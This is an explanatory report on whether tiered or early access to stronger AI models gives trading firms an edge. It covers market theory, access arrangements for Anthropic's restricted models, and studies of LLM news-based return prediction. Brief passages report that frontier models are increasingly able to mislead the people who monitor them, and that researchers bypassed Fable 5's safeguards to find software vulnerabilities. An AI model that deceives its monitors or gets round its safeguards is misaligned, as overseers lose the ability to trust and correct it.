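# Trading Advantage from Privileged Access to Stronger AI Models

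## How could a stronger AI model give a trader an advantage?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and reason in ordinary language. Investment firms use them to read news and company reports, write code and test trading ideas. Developers do not always release the most capable current models, called frontier models, to every customer at the same time. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model with only 40 technology companies, Sherwood News reported in *Anthropic: Our new Mythos model is so powerful, we can't release it*. Giving some customers a stronger, earlier or less restricted model than others is called tiered access.

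A trading firm in the upper tier might forecast prices better than its competitors and profit at their expense. No known study has tested this by running a restricted model against a public one in live trading, so the case for an advantage rests on how markets work and on evidence about public models.

### How news enters prices

A share price is roughly what buyers and sellers together think the company's future payments are worth. When news changes that view, the traders who see it first buy or sell, and their orders move the price until trading on the news is no longer profitable. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and investors expect its profits to grow by 10%. If the company reports 10% growth, the price will probably change little. If it reports 15%, the price may jump to $104 within seconds, and a trader who buys at $104 gains nothing from having understood the report correctly.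 A trader profits from a forecast only if it is more accurate than the one already reflected in the price, or if the trader acts on it before the price moves.

Economists have long argued over how complete this process is. Eugene Fama's 1970 work on efficient markets assumes that prices absorb public information quickly. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot do this perfectly, because nobody could then recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. Public news can be free to obtain but costly to interpret, especially when it is full of negations, conditions and legal qualifiers. A model creates value for a trader if it lowers that cost by more than competitors' tools do. If every investor processed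 all news instantly and traded for free, even a superior model would earn no lasting profit. A firm's advantage depends on how much better its model is than everyone else's, so it can disappear as competitors' models improve.

Trading costs quickly use up a small edge. Traders measure both in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. Kirtac computes net return as gross return minus the cost per trade times turnover (the share of the portfolio bought and sold), and charges 5 basis points on each purchase or sale. At that rate, a fund whose forecasts earn 5 basis points a day before costs loses money if it sells everything each day and buys a new portfolio. It trades twice its own value and pays 10 basis points, so it loses 5 basis points a day even though its forecasts are right on average. If it replaces a quarter of its holdings each day, it pays 2.5 basis points and keeps half of what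 it earned.

Size is another limit, because a large order moves the price against the trader. Kirtac's simulated fund may not trade more than 10% of a stock's daily dollar volume. The fund can use an article for that day's trades only if it was published before the US market opened at 9:30. Otherwise, it has to wait until the next trading day. Without such a rule, a simulation would credit the model with price moves that happened before anyone could have read the article.

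### Measuring an edge

Alpha is the return a trader earns beyond the expected return for the risks they take. If the market rises 12% in a year and a fund with the same exposure to the market's swings also rises 12%, the fund's alpha is zero.

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, usually per year. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (the yield on a safe government bill) divided by the volatility, or standard deviation, of returns. Suppose a strategy earns an average excess return of 0.05% a day, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The daily ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Over a year of about 252 trading days, the average return grows 252-fold, to 12.6%, but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 252, about 15.9, to 7.9%, because good and bad days partly cancel. The annual Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.1 × 15.9, or about 1.6.

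This shortcut holds only if each day's return is independent of the last, as *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) explains. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) warns that the shortcut is not valid in general. If good days tend to follow good days, 1.6 is too high.

Even a genuine ratio of 1.6 is hard to detect over short periods. If returns follow a bell curve, the strategy in the example loses money on about 46% of days. After a full year, its average return is only 1.6 standard errors above zero, and reaching the usual threshold of about 2 takes roughly a year and a half of trading. A firm that switched to a stronger model would need even longer to show that the new model earned more than the old one, and by then both models would probably be out of date.

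The information coefficient measures the quality of forecasts as the correlation between predicted returns and the returns that follow. A perfect stock picker would score 1 and a useless one 0, but in practice scores are tiny. In *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020) describe a model that scores 0.05 or 0.1 as "stellar". They also simulated a model with a true coefficient of 0.05 across 500 stocks. The coefficient measured in a single period fell between about −0.04 and 0.13, and in 16% of the runs the stocks that the model ranked in the top fifth did worse than those in the bottom fifth.

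So small a correlation can still pay, because a trader can apply it many times. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" of 1989, restated in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, gives the relation:

expected information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is similar to the Sharpe ratio but measures return and risk against a benchmark. An information coefficient (the correlation between forecasts and outcomes) of 0.05, applied to 1,000 independent bets a year, gives a ratio of about 1.6. Raising the coefficient to 0.06, a change hardly anyone would notice in the forecasts, gives 1.9. This is the best arithmetical reason to think that a modestly better model could be worth a lot of money. Its weakness is the assumption that the bets are independent. A thousand trades that all depend on one model's reading of the news amount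 to fewer than a thousand independent bets, since the same misreading can spoil many of them at once.

### Data, speed and interpretation

A trader can gain an advantage by having facts that others lack, acting on shared facts sooner, or understanding them better. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) illustrates the difference between data and interpretation with two investors. One visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders, while the other uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit and move the same share price, but only the first has added a fact that was not already public.

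The main source of trading advantage has changed over time, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. Early algorithmic traders such as Renaissance Technologies won by spotting patterns better than others. By the mid-2000s everyone seemed about equally good at this, and firms competed on speed. In the 2010s the advantage seemed to come from unusual data, such as satellite counts of cars in shop car parks. Language models have now shifted competition back towards ideas.

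Interpretation is what a stronger model most plainly supplies. Shimao also gives a formula for what it is worth, in a simplified market with normally distributed signals and correctly fitted forecasts:

value of extra computation = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)

Here γ is the investor's aversion to risk, and I measures how much uncertainty about the asset's payoff disappears once the investor has M, the additional public history that the stronger model can process. The terms after the bar are the current price p, a private clue s, and the results F of a simpler analysis, all of which the investor already knows. Extra computing power is therefore valuable only for the information it adds to these. Even a model that is far better at reading company reports can be worth nothing to a trader if the price already reflects what it finds.

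Whether a stronger model gives a trader a speed advantage depends on the timescale. Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at the trading firm Jane Street, says that some of its strategies must respond within 100 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 30 metres. Blockworks estimates that an advanced LLM could take a million times as long. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading, another trading firm, says that models become more predictive only by becoming slower. A stronger model may well be a handicap in the fastest trading. But it could be faster than the competition over minutes or hours, when the competitor may be a person still reading a long filing or a weaker model that needs several attempts to interpret it correctly.

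A stronger model helps a trader least with obtaining data. It cannot determine this week's orders at a supplier unless someone provides them or a public document implies them. It can make existing data more useful. Lawyers at the firm Skadden note in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) that LLMs can find patterns across card-spending records, app usage and satellite images, but the trader still has to buy that data. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* likewise argues that data, infrastructure and capital still determine which newcomers succeed.

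Better interpretation of public information can partly substitute for private data. Shimao gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, identical anonymous financial information on 50 company-quarters, along with an invented private estimate of the next earnings surprise, and then changed only the estimate. When the information included past stock returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response. The effect is small and was measured in forecasts, not trades, but it is consistent with the idea that a model that interprets public information better has less use for private information.

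The model that matters for a given trade may also be one that no AI company sells. Prices are hard to forecast with machine learning because there is little data, much noise and frequent changes of regime, according to an episode of Signals and Threads, Jane Street's podcast. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading train their own models on their own market data. Blockworks judges that even Mythos is not enough to turn years of such data into a two-minute price prediction. One of Jane Street's Texas sites holds 4,032 GPUs, a type of specialised chip, according to the firm's *A look inside our newest data center*. For firms like these, early access to a general-purpose model probably matters more for reading and research than for price forecasts.

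### Three routes from access to profit

A stronger model can help a trader most directly by interpreting public information more accurately. For example, a program that counts positive and negative words will score "losses were far smaller than feared" as negative, but a capable language model will not. Lipsky (2026), in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*, reports that the asset manager uses the LLM to score the forward-looking parts of news, which carry more information than the rest. A better score leads to a profit only if competitors are slower or less accurate and the gain exceeds the costs. A growing number of studies have tested whether such scores predict returns.

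A stronger model could also speed up investment research. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, says that a colleague built an AI agent that reads an academic finance paper, reproduces it, checks the published results and runs the method on a sample. The agent takes two or three hours per paper, compared with six to eight weeks for staff with master's degrees and doctorates, according to NDTV's *What Takes PhDs Two Months, AI Is Doing In 2 Hours*. In terms of the fundamental law, a firm that tests more ideas may find more independent bets.

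A stronger model may also find more trading ideas that only appear to work. If a worthless idea passes a statistical test by luck one time in twenty, a firm that tests 1,000 worthless ideas will find about 50 that look good. Even impressive research may not raise returns. In October 2025, Ken Griffin said of generative AI that "for uncovering alpha it just falls short" (Bloomberg, *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets*, 2025). By May 2026 he had changed his mind, and *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as 'garbage'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him going home "fairly depressed" after seeing what it could do. The speed and level of the research had impressed him, but he gave no figure for any additional return.

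The remaining route is to trade on knowledge about an AI company or its plans, such as a release date or an unannounced capability, which does not require using the model. Such news can move prices a long way. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) recounts how the Chinese company set off a fall in US stocks in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose on the news of Mythos Preview. Advance knowledge could have been valuable in both cases, though neither is evidence that anyone traded in advance.

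In December 2025, a handful of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The bets raised suspicions of insider trading, but the winners may have guessed well. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company* suggests that staff may learn of some capabilities early, but that there is much they don't know and that much information is public anyway.

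### Why the comparison is with insider trading

People invoke insider trading law because it is the best-known rule against profiting from access that others cannot have. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the US Securities and Exchange Commission restricted companies from tipping off favoured analysts. It objected that the analysts' edge came from access to corporate insiders rather than from "skill, acumen, or diligence". A restricted AI model is hard to place in that contrast because a firm gets it through privileged access, but the model provides something very like skill.

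The law's central term is material nonpublic information (MNPI). Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to invest. It is nonpublic if nobody has made it available to investors generally. The SEC has expressly allowed analysts to combine minor facts into a conclusion that is itself material.

Trading on knowledge of an AI company's plans raises a different legal question from using its model to read filings or speed up research. An unannounced release may itself be MNPI, in which case the question is whether the trader owed anyone a duty to keep it confidential or not to use it. A firm that uses a restricted model to analyze public documents starts from information that everyone has, so the question is whether its exclusive analysis can count as inside information. A firm testing an unreleased model could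 face both questions, because the firm also learns from the tests what the AI company is about to sell. As of July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model.

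## Who gets the strongest models, and when?

For about nine weeks in spring 2026, roughly 50 organisations could use an AI model that was stronger in most respects than any the public could buy. Since then, Anthropic has sold its strongest released model to everyone and reserved only certain uses in cybersecurity and biology for vetted customers. But at least one trading firm has tested a new model before its release, and AI companies' own staff use models that no customer can buy.

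### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic wanted companies to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic later put the initial total at roughly 50, while early press reports gave it as 40.

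Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model by mid-April, according to unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called bank executives to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

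All five banks run large trading businesses, but Anthropic's terms restricted partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Using the model to pick investments would have broken those terms, whether or not it broke insider trading law. The banks' known use fits the terms. In May, *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) cited sources who said the model was finding hundreds to thousands of weaknesses of low to moderate severity. Banks were fixing some flaws in days that might previously have waited weeks.

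The public first got a comparable model on 9 June, nine weeks after the 7 April announcement. Some partners had a longer lead because they had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's staff had the longest lead, since they began using an early version on 24 February, 15 weeks before the public release.

### How much stronger was the restricted model?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills, but the model was also better at general work. The table compares its scores with the best scores Anthropic reported for models on public sale at the time.

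| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in real software | 77.8% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| GraphWalks, longest version | Trace connections through a very long text | 80.0% | 38.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CharXiv, with tools | Reason about charts in scientific papers | 93.2% | 85.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many fields | 64.7% | 53.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
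| OSWorld | Carry out tasks on a computer | 79.6% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026 | Write mathematical proofs | 97.6% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The restricted model's largest leads over the best public models were in programming and in handling very long texts, both of which matter in investment research. An analyst might ask a model to connect a footnote in a filing with a contract described 300 pages earlier, or to write code to test a trading idea. The restricted model added little on the science and mathematics tests, where the best public models already scored close to full marks.

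Mythos Preview was also only slightly better at searching the web for obscure facts, scoring 86.9% on a test called BrowseComp, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6. It used about a fifth as many tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use). But Reuters noted that Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for its best public model, so a search would have cost about the same with either.

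These scores make it plausible that a trader with Mythos Preview could have interpreted public documents better than competitors that spring. They don't establish it, because none of the tests requires a model to forecast a return, and Anthropic ran most of them itself. The gap also narrowed before the nine weeks were over, as Anthropic released two better public models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

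On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

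The public had the new model for three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

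Unequal access therefore lasted longer than nine weeks. In the twelve weeks from 7 April to 1 July, the public could use a model of this class for only about three days. The order covered only the two new versions, so Glasswing partners may have kept Mythos Preview throughout. For up to five days at the end of June, some US organisations had Mythos 5 while ordinary customers had no equivalent.

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement since. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, released on 1 September, states that Fable and Mythos share "identical model weights", meaning the same trained parameters. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who must apply through one of two verification programmes. They pay the same price as the public pays for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input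 tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

For most investors, then, the restricted version now offers almost nothing extra. A request to compare two banks' loan books should get the same quality of answer from either. There are some exceptions:

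- **Biotechnology investors.** At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards. A fund that wanted the strongest model's opinion on how a new drug works may often have received a weaker model's opinion. The figure of 95% is an average over all users and says little about such a fund.
- **Programmers.** The classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A firm writing trading software could therefore have lost the stronger model in the middle of a task. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.
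- **Anyone who could profit from a security flaw.** A trader who knew of a serious, unpublished weakness in a company's software could bet against its shares. Here the restricted version would supply a new fact about the company. Anthropic vets Mythos customers for defensive work, so this would be an abuse of the access.

### Early testing

Trading firms can also get a model before its general release by testing it for the developer. On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the trading firm IMC had found that the model "aced" nearly all of IMC's trading-analysis tests. The tests covered looking up facts, reasoning about concepts, finding the causes of events and calculating expected values. IMC must have had the model before the public did, though Anthropic did not say how much earlier.

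IMC's test of the model on trading analysis is more relevant to trading than the banks' use of Mythos Preview for security work, but it is weak evidence of an advantage. A company chose the comment about the test to promote its product, and a model can answer questions about trading very well without finding any profitable trades. A tester may also lack permission to use an unreleased model in its business.

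Early access may be valuable even if the tester makes no trades before the release, because firms need time to learn how to use a new model. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, told Reuters that before looking for any flaws, his team spent a weekend working out how best to use Mythos Preview and had to build "a whole methodology" around it. A trading firm that has done this work before the release can put the model to use on the first day, while its competitors are still experimenting.

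### Price, volume and country

Money is a modest barrier for a professional investor. Suppose a company's annual report contains 100,000 tokens and the model writes a 2,000-token analysis. With Mythos Preview, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the analysis would have cost $2.75. With Fable 5.2, it costs $0.88. Analyzing the reports of 3,000 companies would have cost about $8,250 with Mythos Preview and costs about $2,640 with Fable 5.2. Either sum is negligible for a hedge fund but noticeable for an individual investor.

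Costs rise quickly when a model works for hours, checks its own results or reads all of a firm's software. Reuters reported that price kept smaller banks from using Mythos Preview, and one of its sources said these banks also lacked the computing power. Large banks shared some of their findings with the smaller ones.

Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode of its 5.2 models that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That could help a firm finish reading an earnings report a minute before its competitors.

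Limits on volume have mostly affected people with subscriptions. When Fable 5 launched, businesses that paid by the token had full access immediately. Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that, because it expected more demand than it could serve. After the suspension, it let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and then charged for further use. Smaller investors are more likely to use subscriptions.

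Location affected access most in the spring. In late April, senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European financial institution with access to Mythos Preview, according to a Reuters report summarised in Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic said it would give UK financial institutions access, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

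The June export controls could have divided traders more sharply by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American traders could have kept using Fable 5 while their foreign colleagues could not. Suspending the model for everyone happened to prevent this. A developer with better identity checks might respond to a similar order by excluding only the people the order covers.

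Some trading firms may choose not to use the strongest models, because their prompts can reveal what they plan to buy. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and answers from models of this class for 30 days to detect misuse, though it says it doesn't train new models on them. Firms worried about secrecy may prefer a weaker model that they can run on their own machines. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its safety checks on data stored by the customer, which should reduce this concern.

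### Other developers and closer ties

OpenAI also has restricted cybersecurity models. It announced a programme similar to Glasswing with GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*, and a GPT-6 Cyber has followed. Judging by their names, these appear to be specialised versions of OpenAI's general models and, if so, are probably as little use to an investor as the current Mythos. Google was a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with one of its main competitors while withholding it from the public.

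Some investment firms have closer relationships with AI developers. The hedge fund ExodusPoint, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic. A partnership can give a fund custom software and help from the developer's engineers. CrowdStrike had to do a lot of work before it could use Mythos Preview well, so such help could be worth more than a few weeks of early access. But a partnership does not by itself show that a fund has a stronger model than other customers have.

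Ownership is even weaker evidence of early access. Jane Street has a stake in Anthropic, but a minority shareholder has no automatic right to use a product early. Jane Street's contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, probably matters more to its trading. The extra computing power lets it train larger models of its own and test more of them, which a competitor could not match by subscribing to Fable.

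The link between High-Flyer and DeepSeek is the closest of all, since Liang Wenfeng runs both. High-Flyer could in principle use a DeepSeek model as soon as it worked. However, DeepSeek releases its main models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Any advantage from the model itself would therefore end when the model is released, although the fund might keep an edge in skilled staff and hardware.

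### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The widest gap is now probably between the leading AI companies and all their customers. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Sources told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but gave no test scores to show how large the gap is. There is public evidence that it is large. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

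Companies have always used their models before selling them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview from February. But some of these models may now never go on sale. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, because the models are hard to control and increasingly able to mislead the people who monitor them. Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others want to stop training new ones.

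Mills describes a proposal for AI companies to keep the models to themselves and sell products based on them for particular kinds of work. An investor might then be able to buy a stronger model's analysis of a contract but not ask the model anything else. The developer would decide which financial tasks to offer, and to whom. It could also use the model to trade on its own account, though there is no public evidence that either company does so.

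### How long can an exclusive lead last?

A restricted model gives its users an advantage only until their competitors can get an equally good model, from the same developer or another. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

The strongest competitors seem to have moved at least that fast. Anthropic's November comparison includes Fable 5.1, which it had released ten weeks earlier, and public models from OpenAI and Google. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that is probably closer to what an analyst does, Fable 5.1 scored 61.5%, about level with Gemini 4 Carbon and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 52.0%. So a lead can disappear within weeks for one kind of work and last longer for another.

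Open-weight models limit how far access can be restricted, because no developer or government can easily withdraw them once people have downloaded them. The best ones are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest public models and further behind the models that AI companies keep for themselves. On particular tasks, they may not lag at all. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

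Restricting access to a model may lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. In distillation, developers train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Developers can start collecting answers from a public model on the day it comes out, but this is much harder when only 50 vetted organisations can use the model, and harder still when it never leaves the laboratory.

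Each of these lags limits the lead that a single model can give, but not the lead of a firm that receives every new model early. A fund that always got new models three months before its competitors would have moved on to the next model each time they caught up.

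## Do language models predict stock returns?

Several studies have found that language models can predict share prices from public text, and that GPT-4 did this better than older or smaller models. The gains look large before trading costs but much smaller after them. The most detailed comparison of models is dated, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Reading headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. About two thirds came from press releases and the rest from news articles. They left out near-duplicates, stories that mentioned a company only in passing, and headlines that just reported a rise or fall in its shares.

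The study used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, a month before the first headline. The training data should therefore not have included what happened next.

Lopez-Lira and Tang told the model to pretend to be a financial expert and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model had to answer "yes" for good news (scored as 1), "no" for bad news (−1) or "unknown" (0), and add a one-sentence reason. They gave it only the company's name and the headline, and did not train it on past returns.

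A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a competitor, Humana, and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial news-scoring service rated the news as good for Humana, at +0.65. GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

Each day, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated buying the shares with good scores and selling short those with bad scores. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

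### The first reaction and the drift

Companies and newspapers published most of the headlines while the stock market was closed. For these headlines, Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the first price reaction, from the previous day's close to the next opening, and the later move, from that opening to that day's close.

GPT-4 was very good at judging the first reaction. The simulated portfolio gained on 93.3% of days, and its average gain was 3.06% a day. GPT-4 could have been right about a smaller share of headlines than that, because the portfolio held an average of 69 companies with good news and 20 with bad news each day, so gains from correct calls could offset losses from many wrong ones.

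Most traders could not have earned this money, because they would have had to hold the shares before the news came out. Lopez-Lira and Tang note that an insider or someone who saw the news early could have.

Anyone who can read the news overnight and trade at the opening can trade on the later move. Prices tended to keep moving in the direction of the first reaction, which economists call drift. The portfolio earned an average of 34 basis points a day from this drift before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, though it made money on only 58% of days. The drift continued at 19 basis points the following day and then stopped.

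Most of the gain came from bad news, with shares sold short contributing 26 of the 34 basis points. The drift was also much stronger in small companies, where a good score was associated with a return about 0.98 percentage points higher over the rest of the day than a bad score. The difference for larger companies was 0.17 points.

For news released during trading hours, GPT-4's scores did not reliably predict returns between one and 15 minutes after a headline, but they did predict returns from 15 minutes until the close. A trader whose model took a minute to score a headline would therefore have missed little of this drift. But the trader would have had difficulty deciding how much to invest after each headline without knowing how many more would arrive that day.

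### What costs leave

The overnight strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day, and its daily turnover is about 190% of the portfolio's value. If buying and later selling a share costs 10 basis points in total, equal to Kirtac's charge of 5 basis points each way, the strategy pays about 19 basis points a day in trading costs and keeps 15 of the 34 it earns. If the total is 20 basis points, the strategy pays 38 a day and loses money.

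Lopez-Lira and Tang's simulations show the same pattern over the whole period. The strategy gained around 700% without trading costs, over 300% at 5 basis points per round trip and over 100% at 10, but it was unprofitable at 20. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day raised the Sharpe ratio at 10 basis points only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34.

Even these figures may be too high. They account for commissions and the trader's effect on prices, but not for the fees short sellers pay to borrow shares, and most of the profit came from short selling. The strategy did not depend entirely on tiny companies, since it still gained over 300% before costs without small companies and shares priced at $5 or less. Its returns declined during the period as more investors began to use language models.

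Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs could exploit the drift. Their example is market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell shares and earn the difference between the two prices. IMC, which tested Fable 5 before its public release, is a market maker. A large fund would find the strategy harder to use because of the size of its orders, especially in the shares of small companies.

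### Did stronger models do better?

Lopez-Lira and Tang gave the same overnight headlines to twelve language models. The table's second column gives the share of days on which a portfolio would have gained from the first reaction. The other columns describe the tradable drift, before costs.

| Model | Days with a gain on the first reaction | Drift return per day (basis points) | Sharpe ratio | Companies sold short per day |
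|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 34 | 2.97 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 29 | 1.66 | 6 |
| DistilBART-MNLI | 87% | 14 | 1.26 | 16 |
| BART-Large | 86% | 12 | 1.05 | 19 |
| BERT-Large | 70% | 16 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 86% | 14 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 11 | 0.78 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | 55% | −1 | −0.11 | 18 |
| FinBERT | 90% | −7 | −0.33 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66% | −5 | −0.43 | <1 |
| BERT | 64% | −6 | −0.47 | <1 |
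| GPT-1 | 53% | −7 | −0.64 | 17 |

The most capable model did best, and most of the basic ones lost money. This fits Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model, in which a language model below a certain threshold of capability is of no use to a trader. But size alone does not explain the ranking, since DistilBART-MNLI, with fewer than 400 million parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some of the weakest models cannot follow instructions, so Lopez-Lira and Tang had to question them differently. These models' poor results may partly reflect trouble with the task itself rather than with finance.

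The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 most closely resembles two firms with access to successive models. The two tied on the first reaction, and their average drift returns were similar, at 34 basis points for GPT-4 and 29 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's much higher Sharpe ratio comes mainly from steadier returns. The ratios imply that its daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.8%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 identified about 20 companies a day to sell short and GPT-3.5 only six, so a single bad call did less damage to the GPT-4 portfolio. The stronger model seems to have helped largely by finding more bets worth making, which also raises risk-adjusted returns under the fundamental law of active management.

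The sample of 670 trading days is short for comparing Sharpe ratios. If daily returns are independent, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.6, so the gap of 1.3 between the two models could partly be luck. Among individual headlines that GPT-4 classified as good or bad, its classifications earned an average of 9.3 basis points of drift, 4.9 more than GPT-3.5's. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is no more than the 5 basis points that Kirtac deducts for a single purchase.

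A firm with enough data may also be able to nearly match GPT-4 with a simpler model. Lopez-Lira and Tang converted headlines into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trained a basic statistical model to predict returns from them. On overnight news, its Sharpe ratio was 2.53, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4. The gap was wider on news released during trading hours, 1.71 compared with 2.63, but there was only a quarter as much data for that news.

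### Which news rewards a stronger model?

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 most when the news was hard to interpret and the market was slow to absorb it. On reports of executives and other insiders trading their own company's shares, GPT-4 earned 13.8 basis points more from the drift. Its advantage was 20.4 basis points on announcements that a company would appear at a healthcare conference, though this estimate is less certain.

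A stronger model earns more from trading on news only if the news is hard to interpret and prices are slow to adjust. Prices continued to drift after dividend announcements, but GPT-3.5 interpreted these as well as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at judging the first reaction to earnings announcements and clinical trials, but there was no reliable drift afterward to trade on. The contrast is starker for the Llama models. On earnings announcements, Llama 2 70B beat Llama 2 7B by 316 basis points on the first reaction but had no advantage on the drift.

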